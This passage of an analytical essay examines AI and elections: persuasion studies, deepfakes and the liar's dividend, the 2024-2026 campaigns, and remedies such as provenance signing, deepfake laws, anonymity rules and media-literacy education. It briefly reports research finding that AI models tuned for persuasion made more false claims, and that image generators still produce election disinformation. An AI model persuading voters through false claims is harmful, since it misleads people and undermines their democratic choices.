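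In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same AI. Over a third of the effect remained a month later. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, opinions shifted by about 16 points on average, but the models also made more false claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped very little.

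These results contradict the claim that AI cannot move people on the other side. They are also hard to reconcile with the line in *Charlatans* that persuasion never enters into it. But a 3.9-point shift on a preference scale is a much smaller effect than 3.9 per cent of voters switching sides, because most people whose preferences move a little still vote as they had planned. The participants had also agreed to talk politics with a machine, which few voters do on their own. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) cite a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also describe work by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, who found that people with political questions mostly ask chatbots for facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than for advice on whom to choose.

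*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla, Quan Le and colleagues, tries to account for the scarcity of attention. It estimates that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 for conventional methods, but finds that conventional methods are much easier to use on a large scale.

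*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2026) tested deepfakes, which none of these three studies did. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. Judging guilt in a made-up case differs from deciding how to vote, but the result suggests that a deepfake can do damage even when viewers know it is fake.

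### Calling real things fake

On 11 August 2024 Trump wrote on his social network that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at her rally in Detroit, and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had attended, and journalists had filmed them. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* describes how, a few weeks earlier, Republicans had said that a genuine phone call from Biden to Harris was AI-generated, based on the output of an unreliable detector.

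Both are attempts to exploit the liar's dividend, and they required only that the audience had heard of deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan, the strongest sceptics, accept that this danger is real and treat it separately from their argument about false content. Their argument therefore does not rule out one of the main ways deepfakes can lead to distrust.

It is less clear whether the trick works. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, published as *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then read a made-up response in which he called the story false. The denial gained him more support than an apology or silence did when the evidence was a written report, but it mostly failed against video. The false denials also did not lower people's general trust in the media, which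 counts against the larger claim that such tactics erode trust in institutions.

The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, however, when convincing fake video was still rare and a video was good proof, so the finding about video is the most likely to be out of date. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts now worry about voters doubting what is real as well as falling for fakes.

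### Venezuela, and what Naím said about 2024

In early 2023 Venezuelan state television broadcast clips from "House of News", supposedly an English-language channel, in which AI avatars posing as presenters praised the country's economic recovery. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, when the authorities were arresting reporters, a group of independent outlets created two avatars, El Pana and La Chama, to read the news so that journalists did not have to show their faces. The Knight study counts the journalists' avatars among the uses of AI that improved public information. The case supports Naím's view that all technology is dual, although the two sides were not equally powerful, because the government also controlled the police.

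Venezuela's government also controlled the electoral council, which declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of the 2024 presidential election without publishing results by polling station. The opposition collected tally sheets from most stations, and these showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by a wide margin. The biggest deception of that election was therefore a false vote total, which did not require AI.

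Naím responded to the fraud rather than the avatars. In an interview with the Spanish magazine *Ethic*, published the day after the vote, he said the fraud was clear (Toro Nader, 2024). He considered leaders who never leave office a greater danger than populism, and feared a second Trump presidency would weaken the checks on executive power. He called AI "incredibly important" and poorly understood, but did not connect it with elections. In March, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2024), he had said everyone already knew who would win in Mexico because the government was intervening so heavily for its candidate. He answered two questions about disinformation at that webinar without mentioning AI. The exception that year was his remark to EFE that people were already using AI for propaganda.

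His column of 8 December on the year's elections, which Primicias reprinted in Ecuador, does not mention AI either, though it does blame technology. Naím draws on Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst who argued in 2014 that the internet would destabilise Western democracies by making existing discontent visible and energising it. Naím adds that voters' expectations grow faster than any state's ability to meet them, and that political systems in which many people hold a veto can't deliver much. In this account, voters' anger is real and does not depend on forgeries. Everyone who is unhappy can now broadcast their complaints, which helps the most strident candidate.

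The Pew Research Center has a simpler explanation for the incumbents' losses. It points to economic trouble, a consistent theme across countries. Neither explanation gives AI much of a role. India also fits poorly with Naím's earlier thinking. In *The Revenge of Power* he credited disinformation with helping Modi's party win a landslide, but in 2024 the party had far better tools for producing disinformation and lost its majority. Naím was more careful in a 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*, where he calls the three Ps a clue to the incumbents' losses and says it is not simple to determine whether they are a cause or an effect.

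### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Most of the sceptics' assessments were about 2024, and the fakes soon became better and more common. Two cases from 2025 match Naím's old scenario more closely than anything in the Knight study. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May, a deepfake showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn and asking people to vote for Javier Milei's candidate. Naím had named Macri as an early target in 2018. Macri's party came third, but polls had already put it third. In October, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote.

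American campaigns used AI more openly. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how the Republican John Reid debated an AI version of his opponent in Virginia, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him in person. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani, who won, as did Hashmi.

By the midterm elections of November 2026 such advertising was routine. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 33 political advertisements made or altered with AI by May and at least 164 by early September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the count reached 220 in October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project's researchers rely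 on news stories, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss subtle uses. Most of the $137 million presumably paid to show the advertisements rather than to make them, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution.

Many of these advertisements were not seriously meant to deceive. One showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the best-known example, which is subtler. It is a video from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. PolitiFact examined AI clips of Talarico reading posts from X and found that the posts were real but the readings were fabricated. Naím had expected a candidate's most radical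 followers to do this sort of thing, but a national party committee released this video under its own name.

The midterms also partly tested Guriev's idea that defences had kept the 2024 elections calm, because several of those defences were now weaker. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six image generators with requests for election disinformation and found real safety improvements at only one company. If defences had been the main restraint on AI disinformation, 2026 should have looked clearly worse. The volume of AI content rose sharply, but nobody has yet shown that it changed a result.

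Javaid (2026) gives an early verdict in the title *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his race, while the Republicans, whose side had run most of the AI ads, lost heavily. These results suggest that the ads had little effect, but Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a party can lose for reasons unrelated to its advertising. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

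## The remedies Naím proposed and doubted

Naím's 2018 column on deepfakes closes with four remedies, which he introduces as proposals already in circulation and then endorses. Governments should force every organisation that makes or distributes photographs or videos to use "technology blocks" that make the material impossible to alter. People should have access to tools that protect them from becoming victims. Courts should be able to punish anyone who uses the technology to defame or harm others. Society should stop tolerating how easy it is to act anonymously online. Naím calls these measures "necessary, but insufficient" and says that much more will be needed, but doesn't specify what.

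### From fighting to adapting

The 2018 column ends with a call to fight the merchants of lies. By May 2023 Naím sounded more resigned. He wrote that efforts to contain the spread and misuse of new technologies do not work, and that the only alternative appears to be "to adapt as quickly as we can". He did not explain what adapting would involve.

He also mentioned the recent call for a moratorium on AI research, neither supporting nor opposing it. He took it as a sign that leading experts shared his intuition that "we're not ready". The open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, was narrower than he suggested. Its signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said they did not mean a pause in AI development generally. They also asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI, and for watermarks and provenance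 systems to help people tell real media from synthetic. These requests are close to two of Naím's proposals from 2018, but he does not mention them.

Naím sounded more practical a few weeks later, in a conversation with Eric Farnsworth that AS/COA's *The Democracy Dialogues Series* dates to 1 June 2023. Farnsworth asked how democracy activists could make sure that AI helps democratic governments rather than authoritarianism and corruption. AS/COA quotes Naím as starting with "Information, education, legislation" and going on to "all kinds of things" that might fill the vacuum in which autocrats had taken power.

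Naím recommended legislation a month after writing that containment fails. The two views are compatible if containment means keeping a technology out of people's hands. Laws against counterfeiting have not eliminated good printers and don't need to. They only have to make forging money risky enough that few people try. Naím's sentence covers misuse as well as spread, so taken literally it implies that his own proposal to punish harmful deepfakes would fail, but the one example he gives concerns only spread.

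### The nuclear comparison

Naím's example is nuclear weapons, which he says continue to spread despite enormous efforts to limit them. They have spread, but slowly, which doesn't mean the efforts failed. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. When Naím wrote his column, 60 years later, nine had it, and only North Korea had joined the group since 1998. South Africa had dismantled its weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Treaties were part of the reason, and American security guarantees also persuaded some allies to do without a bomb. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

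Naím may still be right about AI, because it is much harder to contain than a nuclear bomb. A government that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. Someone who wants a voice-cloning program can download it in minutes, and copying it costs nothing. Governments might be able to restrict the training of the most powerful new models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but they can't recall the programs that already make convincing deepfakes. His conclusion is therefore more plausible than his argument for it, at least for deepfake tools, and it leaves only remedies that work even when anyone can make a forgery.

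### Locks on pictures and video

No technology can stop people from altering a published image, because anyone who can see it can copy it and edit the copy. But engineers can make alterations detectable by attaching provenance data to a media file, a tamper-evident record of where the file came from and how it was edited. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to write a common standard for this data.

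Under that standard, a camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. It combines the hash with a record of the device and the time, and signs both with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate in which an organisation that the checking software trusts vouches for the matching public key. An editor who crops the picture in compatible software adds another signed entry. A reader's software can then recompute the hash, compare it with the signed one, and check the signature with the public key. If someone has changed the picture without recording the change, the hashes do not match.

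A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a deepfake on a screen. The equipment can also have flaws. In 2025 a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's function for combining exposures could make the camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

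The bigger problem is that provenance data is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the original record, and many platforms and messaging apps strip the data when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a description users had to click to see. Some companies add an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but a determined forger can often damage it.

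Naím wanted to protect genuine material, whereas the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark what their systems produce in a form that other software can read. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the accompanying code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. That grace period has only just ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so there is no evidence yet of what the rule achieves.

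One good reason to prefer Naím's approach is that a newspaper that wants readers to believe its video has an incentive to keep the signature, whereas a forger has an incentive to remove a mark or use a downloaded model that never adds one. Signatures could also weaken the liar's dividend, because a broadcaster could show that its footage of a rally is original. They would help less with a secret recording of a politician taking a bribe. The person who made it may have used an old phone or stripped the data for safety. The politician could then cite the missing signature as a reason to dismiss the recording, and that excuse would be more convincing if most genuine footage carried signatures.

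### Tools for the victims

What Naím meant by technologies that protect people from being victims is less clear. He may have meant software that recognises a deepfake quickly enough for the victim to respond. Speed matters most just before a vote, but Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) write in *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información*, a policy paper on Latin America, that no reliable method yet detects AI content with the speed and accuracy needed to limit its worst effects.

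Other researchers have tried to protect pictures in advance. In 2023 a group at MIT released PhotoGuard, which makes invisible changes to a photograph that disrupt AI editing. A year later, other researchers found that simple steps such as enlarging a picture with AI could remove similar protection from artists' work. Such protection also comes too late for politicians, who already have years of unprotected footage online.

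Platforms can do more for people whose likeness is faked, because they only have to find a face, which is easier than deciding whether a video is fake. In October 2025 YouTube began letting some of its creators register their faces, so that they could see AI videos that seemed to use their likeness and ask for their removal. This kind of tool doesn't reach copies on WhatsApp, and somebody still has to decide whether a video is a deception or a legitimate joke.

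### Laws against deepfakes

More than half of the American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, but the laws have done badly in court. California's law let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages, and it allowed parody only with a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case brought by satirists, the United States District Court, E.D. California, held the law unconstitutional. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting free and fair elections from deepfakes. But a law that restricts speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he found that this one did not. He also considered the law to discriminate by viewpoint, because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones.

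Hawaii's law covered advertisements and required a disclaimer throughout a manipulated video, in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly to correct in time. The opposing expert replied that written falsehoods do too, and that fact-checks by ordinary users reduce their spread. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's ruling at length in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Park thought the state could answer false speech with true speech, or teach voters to recognise deception. The state's expert had objected to teaching mainly because it would cost more than a ban, and Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

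Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a political action committee accused of breaking the law won in court. Ambarian (2026) noted in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that the midterms were less than seven weeks away and that voters might see more AI in advertisements in the coming weeks. Minnesota's law is still in litigation, and the state argues that Elon Musk's company has not shown any credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

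These rulings damage Naím's proposal less than they seem to. He asked for laws against people who "defame or cause harm", while California and Hawaii also punished content that merely might cause harm. Both judges contrasted this with defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect and which typically require actual injury. Hawaii conceded that much of what its law restricted was already defamation. The satirists' lawyers added that the state's election fraud law already covered false claims that a candidate had withdrawn, like those in the 2025 fakes in Buenos Aires and Ireland. So the law Naím wanted largely exists in the United States. Its weakness is that a candidate who wins a defamation case a year after the vote gets damages but not the seat.

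Brazil went much further. Before the 2024 municipal elections, its Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaign material, whether they helped or harmed a candidate and even if the person shown had agreed. Campaigns had to label other AI content, and a candidate who broke the ban could lose the right to run or, if already elected, lose office. These penalties are serious, and Brazil's specialised electoral courts work faster than ordinary ones. But it's hard to tell how much the ban achieved, because Becker Castellaro and colleagues found only isolated and limited uses of AI in 2024 in both Brazil and Mexico, and Mexico had no comparable ban.

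The EU mostly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The labels are mandatory even though the code is voluntary. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to an AI system, which addresses Naím's 2023 worry about machines that imitate a voice in conversation. But the labelling duty does not cover personal, non-professional uses of AI, which may well exempt a candidate's unofficial supporters. Labels also do less than legislators hope, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that viewers often relied on a fake confession even after a specific warning.

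Lawmakers have had more success with sexual deepfakes, the subject that opened Naím's 2018 column. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. In the United States, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state. These bans also matter for elections, because Becker Castellaro and colleagues found that degrading fakes disproportionately target women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Because the bans restrict the tools themselves, they will test Naím's claim that containment does not work.

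### Anonymity

The best argument for Naím's fourth proposal is that a law against harmful deepfakes is of little use if nobody can identify the forger. This argument follows from his prediction that unauthorised supporters would make some of the fakes. But investigators sometimes find forgers without a general ban on anonymity. They traced the robocall that imitated Joe Biden through the phone companies that had carried it.

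South Korea tried the general approach in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. By the government's own count, malicious comments fell only from 13.9 to 13 per cent of the total in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one company's sites, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

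Requiring verified names would do much more harm in an autocracy. In November 2025 a Venezuelan court sentenced Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old doctor, to 30 years in prison over a WhatsApp voice message criticising Nicolás Maduro. In 2024 Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to hide their identities because they feared arrest. A rule that made every Venezuelan post under a verified name would have given the government a list of its critics. Naím's column surprisingly does not mention this danger, although he has spent much of his career opposing that government.

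A more careful rule would let people stay anonymous unless a judge found strong evidence that they had committed a serious offence. That could work in a country with independent courts, but judges like those on Chávez's packed supreme court would unmask anyone the president asked them to. The same objection applies to laws against false content, because an elected leader who is dismantling the checks on his power can use a deepfake law against a genuine recording of himself.

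### Education

Naím gave no details when he mentioned education to Farnsworth. Education is the only one of his remedies aimed at what people are willing to believe, which the sceptics consider the real limit on disinformation. In 2020 Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published a test of a very cheap version, Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news. They showed the tips to some of nearly 5,000 Americans and then asked everyone to judge headlines. The share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 per cent, and some of the improvement lasted for several weeks. The tips also worked briefly for a highly educated online sample in India, but had no effect in a largely rural part of the country's north.

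The Americans who read the tips also became slightly less likely to believe genuine headlines. Emma Hoes and colleagues found the same side effect in a 2024 study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

A small loss of trust in true stories can matter a lot because most news is true. If a person sees 100 stories and five are false, a lesson that makes her eight percentage points less likely to believe a false story leads her to believe 0.4 fewer of them on average. If the lesson also makes her one point less likely to believe a true story, she believes 0.95 fewer true ones. Believing one dangerous falsehood may do more harm than disbelieving several true stories, so these numbers alone don't show whether the lesson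 helps overall. But education of this kind could easily add to the general distrust that Naím fears.

The evidence on deepfakes is worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about political deepfakes did not help them pick out the fakes, and made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. This casts doubt on the Hawaii ruling in which Park treated education as a workable substitute for a ban. Teaching people to check who published a video seems more promising than teaching them to look for strange hands or blinking, because the visual flaws disappear as the technology improves. But it works only if people trust some publishers, and in Naím's account of post-truth, autocrats attack that trust first.
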